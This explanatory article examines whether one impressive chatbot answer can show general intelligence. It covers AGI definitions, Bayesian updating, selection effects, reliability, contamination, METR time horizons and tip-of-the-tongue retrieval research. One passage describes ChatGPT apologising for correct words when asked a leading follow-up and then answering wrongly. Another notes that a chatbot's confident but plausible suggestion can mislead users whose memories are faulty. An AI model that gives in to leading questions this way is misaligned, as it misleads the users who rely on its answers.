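# Does one impressive answer show general intelligence? Informal tests for AGI and what a rigorous test would need

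## What general intelligence means and what a test can show

People often judge whether an AI system is generally intelligent from a single exchange. For example, a user who can't remember an actor's name tells a chatbot that he has a gravelly voice and played the sheriff in a film with a flood. The chatbot gives the right name, and the user concludes that it must be generally intelligent.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's. The term caught on as a criticism of AI research. By the late 1990s a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but some researchers felt that their field had settled for single tasks and lost sight of broadly capable machines, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* They called the single-task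 programs "narrow AI". According to IBM, the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the name AGI in 2007 with a book of that title, at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind.

Beyond that, researchers disagree about which abilities count, how well a system must perform, and whom it should be compared with. Anyone who wants to test for AGI has to settle those questions first, because each definition requires a different test.

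### Four definitions and the tests they call for

In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the 2007 book, Pennachin and Goertzel want a system to have "the ability to solve general problems in a non-domain-restricted way", as a human can. They also want it to learn from its surroundings and its teachers, and to get better at new types of problem as it meets more of them. Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *The Start Button Problem* (2025) cites that definition alongside a later one from Goertzel, that a generally intelligent system should cope with problems quite different from those its creators anticipated.

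To apply this definition, a tester needs problems from many fields, including some that the developers could not have prepared for, and needs to return later to see whether the system has learned anything. A published list of questions soon stops being useful, because developers who have read it can prepare for everything on it. The actor question is a poor test because naming actors is a very foreseeable use of a chatbot. The definition also has no pass mark, since nobody has said how wide "a wide range" is. Pennachin and Goertzel concede that even human intelligence is "not all that general", because much of it serves social life, vision and movement, and people are slow and clumsy outside those areas.

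Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, sets a much higher bar. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he defined AGI as a system that can "exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". He meant that it could devise a new theory of physics on the level of Einstein's, create a new genre of art on the level of Picasso's, and control a body as well as an elite athlete does. Kantrowitz objected that such a machine would count as superintelligent. Hassabis answered that individual humans had done these things, rarely, with ordinary human brains. That is true, but his standard combines the best achievements of the whole species, and no individual would meet it.

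Because the definition includes the word "all", one clear and lasting failure is enough to deny that a system is AGI, but no number of successes quite establishes that it is. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) describes the launch essay of the DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that Hassabis and Legg help direct. The essay uses nearly the same definition and counts it against today's systems that they still fail at some basic tasks.

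*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the machine with one well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on over a century of test results. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each counts for 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57%. The list leaves out physical skill, which Hassabis includes, and specialised professional know-how.

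This definition calls for a battery of tasks like the ones psychologists give people, and it is specific enough to place the actor question. "Who is this?" is one of the sample questions for popular culture. Popular culture and current affairs both fall under "culture", which is worth 2 points out of 100. So the user with the half-remembered actor has tested part of those 2 points, and perhaps a small part of the 10 for retrieving stored knowledge without making things up.

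The last of the four definitions is a grid that rates AI systems on two scales, how well they perform and how general they are. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in 2023. In the summary given by *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), an "Emerging" system performs like an unskilled human, a "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The scales are separate, so a system can perform very well without being general. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a Virtuoso but a narrow one, and a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else.

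Rating a system by human percentiles requires testing people too, because nobody can say that a system names actors as well as the median skilled adult until a fair number of skilled adults have tried. Yet the proposal, as Scientific American points out, does not specify which tasks to use, how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to establish the human level for comparison. Morris called the choice of tasks "an active area of research". The comparison group also varies. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the proposal's label "Competent AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, but omits the word "skilled". That matters a good deal for the actor question, because the median regular at a film quiz would probably identify the sheriff, while the median adult may never have seen the film.

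With definitions this far apart, people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against six families of definition. The claim held under one, which considers only task performance, and failed under three, including the psychometric approach of Hendrycks and colleagues. A fifth, based on economic value, left it undecided for lack of evidence about replaced labour, and the sixth rejects yes-or-no verdicts. He chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight for the systems of late 2026. His explanation of why the verdicts differ is more durable. A phrase like "better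 than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort, and the answer depends largely on how those are specified.

That is some of the background to the disagreement in September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra (as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*) and Legg called it premature to declare AGI achieved. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, takes a more radical view. She told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", only different abilities for different problems, some of them in tension with each other. If she is right, a tester can still measure many abilities, but the total score does not measure a general intelligence behind them.

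None of the four definitions includes consciousness, although Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google remarks in Musser's article that people who use the term AGI often have that in mind too. A system also doesn't have to resemble a human. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that Legg and Hutter's definition applies equally to people and machines, and a chatbot that wrote stilted, robotic prose could still have named the actor.

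### A performance, a skill and a general ability

The exchange about the actor could support three claims. The narrowest is that the system performed well once, giving the right name for this description. A broader claim is that it has a skill and can usually name people from descriptions of this kind. The user jumped to the broadest claim, that the system has general ability and can handle most of the mental tasks that people can.

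*AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual do well across a range of information-processing tasks, and treats general intelligence as the ability whose range covers all cognitive tasks. Testers can't observe an ability directly, so they infer it from performances. The wider the range of tasks the ability is supposed to cover, the more varied those performances need to be.

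For the performance, the film's cast list settles the matter. (The user's relief on hearing the name is weaker evidence, since the user had forgotten it.)

Showing the skill takes more work, partly because testers must decide what "descriptions of this kind" means. The same success could be evidence of skill at naming Hollywood actors, famous people from anywhere, or anything half-remembered, including songs and novels. A system might be good at identifying Hollywood actors but bad at identifying supporting actors from 1970s Tamil cinema, and one transcript is consistent with both a broad skill and a narrow one. Testers therefore have to set the range before they start, so that enthusiasts can't widen the claim after each success or sceptics narrow it after each failure.

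General ability is even harder to establish. Naming a thousand actors correctly would be almost no evidence that a system can follow the rules of an unfamiliar board game, or remember on Tuesday a correction it got on Monday. People still infer general ability from narrow success, which is reasonable when they judge other people, because humans who do well on one set of mental questions tend to do well on others. Machines may not follow that pattern. Mitchell gives the example of a standardised exam, where a machine may be unable to do things that a person with the same mark could do. In early 2025, Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* described models that answered doctoral-level science questions but miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Later models avoid many such mistakes, but the mistakes showed that a machine can succeed at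 hard tasks and still fail at easy ones.

### Some vocabulary for testing

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, much like a student's exam. An example would be five hundred descriptions of actors, each with one correct name. The user's question is not a benchmark, because it is a single task with no scoring rule beyond the user's own satisfaction.

**Reliability** is how often a system succeeds when given the same kind of task repeatedly. Suppose a user describes the same actor in ten different wordings and gets the right name six times. A user who tried only one of those six wordings would be as impressed as if the system were always right. Real systems have this problem. Hassabis, speaking in Delhi in February 2026, called them "jagged intelligences", very good at some things and very poor at others, "including sometimes the same thing". Hindustan Times' *Artificial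 Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years* reports his example that models that can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad could still get elementary mathematics wrong if someone posed the question in a certain way.

**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. If the five hundred descriptions were copied word for word from online biographies, a high score might reflect memory for text and be weak evidence of an ability to work from a person's vague recollection. Amelia Hardy, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Science News that it is hard to know whether tests measure what people care about.

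A test score alone may not show which ability the test measured. In 2019 François Chollet released ARC-AGI, a test meant to measure flexible reasoning, in which a model sees a few examples of patterns in coloured squares and has to complete a new one. José Hernández-Orallo, who studies AI evaluation in Valencia, thought the test might only measure how well a model recognises images, since earlier language models had solved similar puzzles once someone described the grids in words. A model that reasons poorly may get the same low score as one that recognises images poorly, so testers have to present the puzzles in different ways and compare the results.

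A **human baseline** is how well people score on the same test under stated conditions. For example, two hundred adults might be given the five hundred descriptions, with two minutes for each and no search engine. The conditions matter as much as the score, because most of those adults would do far better with a search engine and an hour, and a system that had looked superhuman might then look ordinary.

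The **harness** is the software around a model during a test, which controls the model's tools, its memory and how many attempts it gets. The same model may identify the actor when its harness allows a web search and fail when it doesn't. Harnesses differ between tests, so researchers have tried to standardise them. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes one attempt, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, usually with tools) through the same harness on nine benchmarks. An ordinary chatbot also has a harness, which the user at the start probably didn't consider. If the chatbot looked the film up online, its answer was partly due to the search engine.

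## How much one correct answer should change a judgement

Naming one actor can't establish general ability, but it may still be some evidence of it. The user can work out how much with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence. The user has to estimate how likely it seemed, before the question, that the chatbot is generally intelligent, how likely a correct answer would be if it is, and how likely a correct answer would be if it isn't.

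The sums are easiest in odds. A user who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the chatbot is generally intelligent has odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule is then:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

The **likelihood ratio** is the probability that a generally intelligent system would answer correctly, divided by the probability that a system without general intelligence would.

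Suppose that 90% of general systems could name the actor from the user's description, and so could 60% of systems without general ability. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. A correct answer then raises the odds that the chatbot is general from 1:9 to 1.5:9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 14%. So the user who declared the chatbot generally intelligent had reason to raise the estimate by only about four percentage points.

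Now suppose that only 5% of systems without general ability could have answered. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18, so the odds become 18 to 9 and the estimate rises to about 67%.

General systems have a 90% chance of success in both examples, so the results differ only because the other systems succeed at different rates. Users have little basis for judging those rates. They tend to base their estimate on how hard they found the question themselves, and someone who has spent all evening trying to remember an actor will think the question was very hard.

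How hard a task is for people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software, each with a measured or estimated time for a skilled person to complete it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares those times with how difficult the tasks were for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose with human time. These results give almost no reason to be much more impressed by an AI system's success on a half-hour task than on a two-minute one.

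A more direct approach is to ask the same question of systems that nobody considers general, such as models several years old. If most of them name the actor, the question is easy for machines, even if the user found it hard.

The 90% may also be too high. A general system at the level of the median adult might not know the answer, though people usually assume that a general system would be almost certain to. Suppose such a system had a 30% chance of naming the actor, against 60% for a narrower one whose developer had trained it on every film database on the web. A correct answer would then halve the odds that the system was general, so an estimate of 10% would fall to about 5%.

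The new estimate also depends on the starting one. After a correct answer to the hard question, someone who began at 1% should be at about 15%, and someone who began at 50% should be at about 95%. They may agree about how strong the evidence is and still disagree about the chatbot, perhaps because they started with different definitions of AGI. The arithmetic also sets no threshold at which an estimate becomes a discovery. Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere for AI, made a similar point in WIRED's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023), saying she thought it very unlikely that AGI would be a single event that researchers could check off.

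### Other explanations for a correct answer

The 67% is correct only if the 5% is, and the 5% assumes, often wrongly, that a system without general ability has no easier way to get the answer.

The best known is **contamination**, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. Even a small chance of it matters a lot for a hard question. Suppose any system trained on the question would get it right, and there is a 5% chance that the developer trained this system on it. A system without general ability now succeeds almost 10% of the time instead of 5%, and the estimate after a correct answer drops from 67% to about 51%. With a 30% chance of contamination, it drops to about 24%. For the easy question, a 5% chance makes almost no difference, because most systems would have got it right anyway. So testers most need to rule out contamination for the questions that look most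 impressive.

The simplest check is to write a new question. Another is to compare a system's results on published and secret questions. METR (2026) did this with its task suite, about 15% of which is public, as part of an analysis of its own modelling choices. METR summarises each model's results as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR expects the model to complete half the time. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%, some up and some down. But the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

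Contamination would produce roughly that pattern. Most of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one task that the previous model, Opus 4.5, had always failed. When METR asked, Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR also noted that Opus 4.6 did unusually well on other optimisation problems of the same type, and it suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the result. That seems plausible, though outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for part of it.

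Developers can also train a model heavily on tasks of the same type without using the test itself. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this makes METR's results unlikely to generalise, because many of the tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which AI companies were working hard on anyway. At the time, METR's suite had only 14 tasks of the lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two more successes could considerably lengthen a model's measured time horizon. New questions of a familiar type don't correct for this kind of training, so the tester has to use a different type of task.

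To rule out help from a web search, the tester can switch off the search tool or read the system's log. The tester can also reasonably leave search on and give people the same tool. METR does roughly this, generally giving its human contractors the same instructions and tools as the AI systems.

A tester can check for luck more easily, by asking the same question again in several fresh conversations. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so they can get a question right in one conversation and wrong in the next. METR usually runs each model six to eight times on each task.

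A leading question is harder to spot, because the person who asks it often doesn't realise it contains a hint. In December 2024 the economist Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's model o1 "a very good economist" and invited people to stump it. Scott Sumner, another economist, took up the challenge on Econlib. He asked what happens to the quantities of oil consumed and produced if the price of oil rises and the market stays in equilibrium. The answer depends on why the price rose. People consume more oil if demand has grown, and less if supply has shrunk. Sumner couldn't find o1, so he used a smaller OpenAI model, which got the question wrong.

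One of his readers then asked GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, the same question, but also asked it to avoid "the fallacy of reasoning from price change". The model gave a perfect answer three times out of four and a good one the fourth time. Another reader found that Anthropic's Claude got the question wrong, then corrected itself when told that it was reasoning from a price change. But the only hard part of the question is noticing that fallacy, and both readers had pointed it out. To avoid giving such hints, a tester can fix the wording in advance and have someone who doesn't know the answer ask the question.

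Sumner's post also shows how much depends on the judge. He read an essay that o1 had written for Cowen about why inflation is so hard to predict, and thought it mostly "empty clichés and irrelevant comments". He wasn't impressed in his own field, monetary economics, though he wrote that he was already highly impressed outside it. He compared this to reading a newspaper, which seems less clever whenever it covers a subject the reader knows well. His low opinion of the essay may have been partly a disagreement between economists, but a judge who can't see the mistakes will still pass answers that an expert would fail.

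The remedy is to have experts mark the answers, ideally without knowing who or what wrote them. Expert marking can change the result a good deal. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations in November 2026, and its own researchers scored them and considered none useful. A casual reader might well have thought some of them excellent.

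### The best answer out of twenty

People share the exchanges that surprise them. Few would post a screenshot of a chatbot failing to name an actor, or naming one everybody knows, so the exchanges that others see are unrepresentative. Because of this **selection effect**, a correct answer can provide almost no evidence, even if it is genuine.

A system that succeeds on only 10% of hard questions still has about an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 tries, because the chance that it fails all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Those tries could come from one persistent user, or from 20 users who ask one question each, only one of whom gets a correct answer to post.

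The same correct answer can justify different conclusions, depending on how it was selected. Suppose two observers each start with a 10% estimate that a system is general, and both assume that a general system would get 90% of these questions right and a non-general one 10%. The first observer picks a question, asks it once and gets the right answer. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the estimate rises to 50%. The second sees only the best result out of 20 tries. A general system would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, but a non-general one had an 88% chance of doing so too. The likelihood ratio is about 1.14, so the estimate rises only to about 11%.

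To judge a striking transcript, a reader needs to know how many other attempts there were. That number is usually unknown, because nobody counts the conversations that people close and forget. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing the questions in advance and reporting every result. METR does something like this when it calculates a success rate from all of the model's runs on a task instead of the best one.

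The same problem can affect more formal arrangements. Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, made a public bet about AI progress with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. A reader complained that the terms didn't make clear whether a success had to be repeatable. A single fluke, such as one brief without any invented facts, might count, so the bet seemed open to cherry-picking.

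Sceptics can cherry-pick as well. If a system gets an easy question right 99% of the time and 500 people ask it, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of them will get a wrong answer to share.

### How often the system would succeed again

Even with no contamination, hints or selection, one success is consistent with almost any level of reliability. After one success in one attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for the system's true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The lower end is 2.5% because a system with that rate would still get a single question right one time in 40, just often enough to keep the rate inside the interval. A user who has seen one correct answer therefore can't rule out that the system nearly always fails.

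A few more attempts narrow the estimate less than people might expect. Six correct answers out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88% for the true success rate. Ten out of ten is still consistent with any true rate above about 69%.

METR's data show that a model may be able to do a task but be far from doing it reliably. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizons. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and times those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

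The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite, the longest METR had recorded up to then. It could do about half of the tasks of that length. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, so tasks had to be less than a tenth as long for it to succeed four times out of five. Somebody who watched it finish one task of nearly five hours might have overestimated how reliably it could do others of that length.

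The curve has a simple formula. If h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, then for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8 the bracket is ¼, and the two published figures for Opus 4.5 imply that 1/β is about 1.7. With p = 0.99, the same formula gives a horizon of about seven seconds. This shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises, but the figure shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

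Some of the gap between the horizons also comes from the choice of curve. AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and those failures flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this on Opus 4.6 by treating it as having passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Corrections of that size would narrow a tenfold gap considerably but wouldn't close it.

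A 50% success rate could also mean either that a model has an even chance on every task of a given length, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest. METR found something in between for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the remainder. So a user who asks the same question ten times and gets ten correct answers may have chosen one that the system always gets right. Repeating a question is a good check for luck, but finding out how well the system handles that kind of question requires asking different ones.

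Newer models have longer horizons. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its existing estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11%. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours soon afterwards, but that figure is very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for it runs from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, reached about 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about 4 hours at 80%. METR considered its suite unreliable beyond 16 hours. It has since added much longer tasks, and its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

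In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the reaction to the Mythos result. He calls 50% a low bar and thinks the main problem with generative AI has always been reliability. He is right that a graph of 50% success can't by itself show whether the system is reliable. But the 80% horizons have been growing too, and METR reports that their trend is very similar to the 50% trend. METR expects the same at higher success rates, although nobody has measured them well enough to be sure.

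A success rate also may not hold for tasks unlike those used to measure it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at data that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use inside their own companies. AI systems succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, even after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Part of the difference from METR's figures, which are in hours, comes from how people measure time. METR's contractors are new to each task, while a company's own staff know the work and may do it up to ten times faster. Naam calculates gaps of 33 and 41 times, too large for familiarity alone to explain, though he compares the companies' data with an extrapolation of METR's results rather than with results METR measured. Even so, someone who has only seen a model succeed on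 tidy tasks should be slow to predict how it will do on messy ones.

### When the answer is wrong

Bayes' rule works the same way for failures. In the first example, 90% of general systems and 60% of the others could name the actor, so 10% and 40% would fail. The likelihood ratio of a failure is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or ¼, which lowers the odds from 1:9 to 1:36 and the estimated probability that the system is general from 10% to about 3%. A correct answer would have multiplied the odds by only 1.5, so failing an easy question is stronger evidence than passing it.

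General systems pass each of the two questions 90% of the time, while other systems pass the easy one 60% of the time and the hard one 5%.

| Estimate before | Easy question, right | Easy question, wrong | Hard question, right | Hard question, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 3% | 67% | 1% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 95% | 10% |
| 90% | 93% | 69% | 99% | 49% |

Failing the hard question lowers the estimate a lot here only because general systems almost always pass it. That won't be true of most hard questions. A person's failure to prove a difficult theorem, for example, doesn't usually make us doubt their general intelligence. If general systems passed the question only half the time, a failure would lower the estimate from 10% to between 5% and 6%.

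Some people think that one failure on an easy task is enough to refute general intelligence. In a well-known example from 2023, WIRED asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, for ten six-letter words with k as the third letter. The list included "market" and "wicket", where k is the fourth letter. When WIRED asked which words broke the rule, ChatGPT included "hikers", which follows it. WIRED wondered whether GPT-4 could really be "smarter" than humans if it couldn't do this.

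The argument is that a generally intelligent system can do whatever any competent person can do, and any competent person can find the third letter of a word. This system can't, so it isn't generally intelligent. Under Bayes' rule, the argument assumes that a general system has no chance of failing this task. The likelihood ratio is then zero, and so is the final estimate that the system is general, however strong the earlier evidence was.

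One wrong answer can be strong evidence against general intelligence, but it isn't a refutation, because people also slip. They misread questions, miscount letters and call their children by the wrong names. METR mentions research that puts the human failure rate on trivial tasks at between 0.5% and 1%. If general systems fail a question 1% of the time and other systems fail it 40% of the time, a failure divides the odds that a system is general by 40. Someone who began at 10% should drop to about 0.3%, and someone who began at 90%, because of a lot of other evidence, should drop to about 18%. If the question is so easy that even systems without general ability fail it only 2% of the time, the person who began at 90% should still be at about 82%.

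METR's horizons also make people look slightly better than they are, because METR times only their successful attempts. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to take account of people's failed attempts. The AI models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%, because skilled professionals had sometimes failed at tasks in their own fields.

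But that reply applies only to slips. A person who miscounts the letters in a word will usually get it right on a second look. If a system slips 1% of the time at random, the chance of three failures in three fresh conversations is one in a million, so a system that fails all three almost certainly has a lasting weakness. WIRED repeated its test with different wordings. The chatbot sometimes got the whole list right, but then it often apologised anyway and answered the follow-up questions wrongly. So its trouble with the letter k was more than one slip, even though it could sometimes do the task. A lasting weakness rules out AGI under Hassabis's definition, but in a scored battery of tests the system might lose only a few points for it.

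A wrong answer, like a right one, can have causes unrelated to the system's ability. The question may be ambiguous, a tool may be broken, or a follow-up such as "which of these are wrong, if any?" may lead a chatbot to apologise for words that were fine. Sometimes the tester has the wrong system. Sumner put his oil question to a different model from the one Cowen had praised, o1. Several of his readers then tried it on o1, which answered correctly, and Sumner updated his post to say so.

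## Recalling a half-remembered celebrity name as a test

The question about the gravelly-voiced sheriff is an example of a more general test. A user who can't remember a famous person's name gives a vague description, perhaps with some details wrong, and the system has to supply the name. The system passes if the user recognises the name. The test has no fixed list of people, no scoring rule and no human baseline.

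A correct answer impresses people partly because they have just failed to recall the name themselves. They can also usually check the answer at once by recognizing the name, which isn't true of most hard questions. Judging a chatbot's legal opinion, for example, may take a lawyer. Relief probably adds to the effect. Arguello, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *Tip of the Tongue Known-Item Retrieval*, cite research showing that people in a tip-of-the-tongue state are more frustrated than other searchers while they don't know the answer, and more satisfied when they learn it.

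### Why people recognise names they can't recall

Psychologists call the user's condition the **tip-of-the-tongue state**, which means knowing who or what you mean but being unable to produce the name. Roger Brown and David McNeill studied it experimentally in 1966 by giving people definitions and asking for the words. Sometimes participants couldn't produce a word but felt sure they knew it. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking*, summarise the main finding as partial access. Participants often knew the word's first letter, its number of syllables or where the stress fell.

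*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) outlines the usual explanation, in which a speaker first prepares a concept, then selects a word for it, then works out how the word sounds. In the tip-of-the-tongue state, the speaker has the concept but fails at a late step. When someone else suggests the name, the speaker only has to judge whether it belongs to the person they have in mind. That is why a user who has failed all evening to recall an actor's name can confirm a chatbot's suggestion in a second.

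The user's judgement can be wrong, though. In *Tip of the Tongue Query Elicitation for Simulated Evaluation* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2025), seven paid participants looked at pictures of well-known people and said 1,279 times that they recognised the person. In 816 of those cases they also thought they could name the person, but 95 of their names (about 12%) were wrong. In another 413 cases they couldn't recall the name and wrote a description instead. After seeing the person's Wikipedia page, they said in 59 of these cases (14%) that this wasn't who they had meant.

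Those participants made their mistakes without any prompting. A chatbot that confidently suggests a plausible actor could lead a user into more mistakes, especially if the user's memory mixes up two people. He and colleagues didn't measure how often that happens, but people's memories are certainly unreliable. Arguello and Ferguson mention an analysis of 2,755 questions on Yahoo! Answers from people trying to find a particular website, film, song or other item. In 240 of them, the asker had misremembered something, such as which actor was in a film. If a system treats a false detail as true, it may find somebody who fits the description better than the right person does, and the user may well accept that name.

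### How a search system finds the name

Search engine researchers call this type of task **known-item retrieval**, which means finding a particular thing the searcher has met before, from an incomplete description. Arguello, Ferguson and their co-authors analysed 1,000 requests from a website where people ask for help with forgotten films. People described the films, when and where they had watched them, and what they had already tried. An ordinary search system could use the descriptions of the films but not the memories of watching them, and expressions of doubt did surprisingly little harm to its results.

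In an example from *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026), someone is trying to recall an actor's name. The person remembers that the actor has recently been in television commercials, "for casinos maybe", and is the only man, or one of two, on a talk show with several women. The person is pretty sure it isn't the one with Whoopi Goldberg. The answer is Jerry O'Connell.

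Mukhopadhyay and colleagues built a system that answers requests like this one by searching 6.4 million Wikipedia articles. A small language model first rewrites the request as a short search query. It is instructed to remove filler and expressions of doubt, drop negative statements unless they are crucial, and not guess any names. The O'Connell request might become "actor, male host on talk show with several women, casino or games commercials". Leaving out Whoopi Goldberg's name would help, because including it would make a keyword search favour articles about her and the show that the writer had ruled out.

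The system then fetches candidates with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. BM25 scores an article higher the more often it contains the query's words, and gives rare words more weight. It can miss the right article if the writer and Wikipedia use different words, such as "commercials" and "advertising campaign".

To reduce that problem, the system also compares meanings. Three other models turn the query and each article into vectors, which are lists of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system uses these to reorder the articles that the keyword search found. (Other search systems use vectors to fetch the candidates in the first place.)

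Finally, the system re-ranks the most promising candidates. One model reads the query together with each article and scores how well they match. A much larger language model then compares the leading candidates and puts them in order. To save time, it reads only the first 500 characters of each article, so it would miss O'Connell's commercials if the article mentioned them further down. This last step is more like recognition than recall, because the large model chooses from names that the earlier steps supplied.

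If the first search misses the right article, the later steps can't recover it. With rewritten requests, the first search found the right article about 21% more often, and the quality of the final ranking improved by about 34%. The evidence that rewriting helps with false memories is much weaker. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues sorted 100 requests by type, only seven involved a false memory. The first search found the right article for three of those seven with the original wording and five with the rewritten wording, a difference that could easily be luck.

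### What the TREC competition measured

The O'Connell request comes from the 2025 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test search systems on the same material. Nine groups, including the organisers, submitted 32 sets of results. For each request, a system had to rank up to 1,000 articles from a collection of 6,407,814, with the right one as high as possible.

Of the 622 requests, 172 came from the forgotten-films website, and language models wrote 300 on subjects ranging from cheeses to types of cloud. People working for the US standards agency NIST wrote the remaining 150, of which 53 were about celebrities, 47 about landmarks and 50 about films.

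The organisers needed writers who were in a tip-of-the-tongue state, so they used the picture method that He and colleagues had developed. Each writer saw a picture of a celebrity, and got a new one if they didn't recognise the person. Only writers who recognised the person but couldn't recall the name went on to write a description. A progress bar turned green once they had written 300 characters. They then saw the person's Wikipedia page and had to confirm that this was who they had meant. This method is a big improvement on the informal test because the organisers know the right answer before any system suggests one.

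The main measure was NDCG@1000 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first 1,000 results). With one right article per request, it reduces to a simple formula:

score for one request = 1 / log₂(rank of the right article + 1)

The system scores 1 on a request if the right article comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, 0.29 if it comes tenth and 0.10 if it comes thousandth. If the article isn't in the list, the score is 0. A system's overall result is its average score over all requests.

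The best system scored 0.68, and the best keyword baseline scored 0.17. These scores aren't the percentage of requests for which a system put the right article first, which Arguello and colleagues don't report. However, the best system included the right article somewhere in its list for 91% of requests, and the average of 1 divided by the article's rank was 0.63. Those two figures imply that it put the right article first for between about 35% and 63% of requests. That range matters for a comparison with chatbots because a chatbot usually suggests one name rather than a list of a thousand.

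The baseline's list of 1,000 articles included the right one for only 49% of requests, which shows that the task takes more than matching words.

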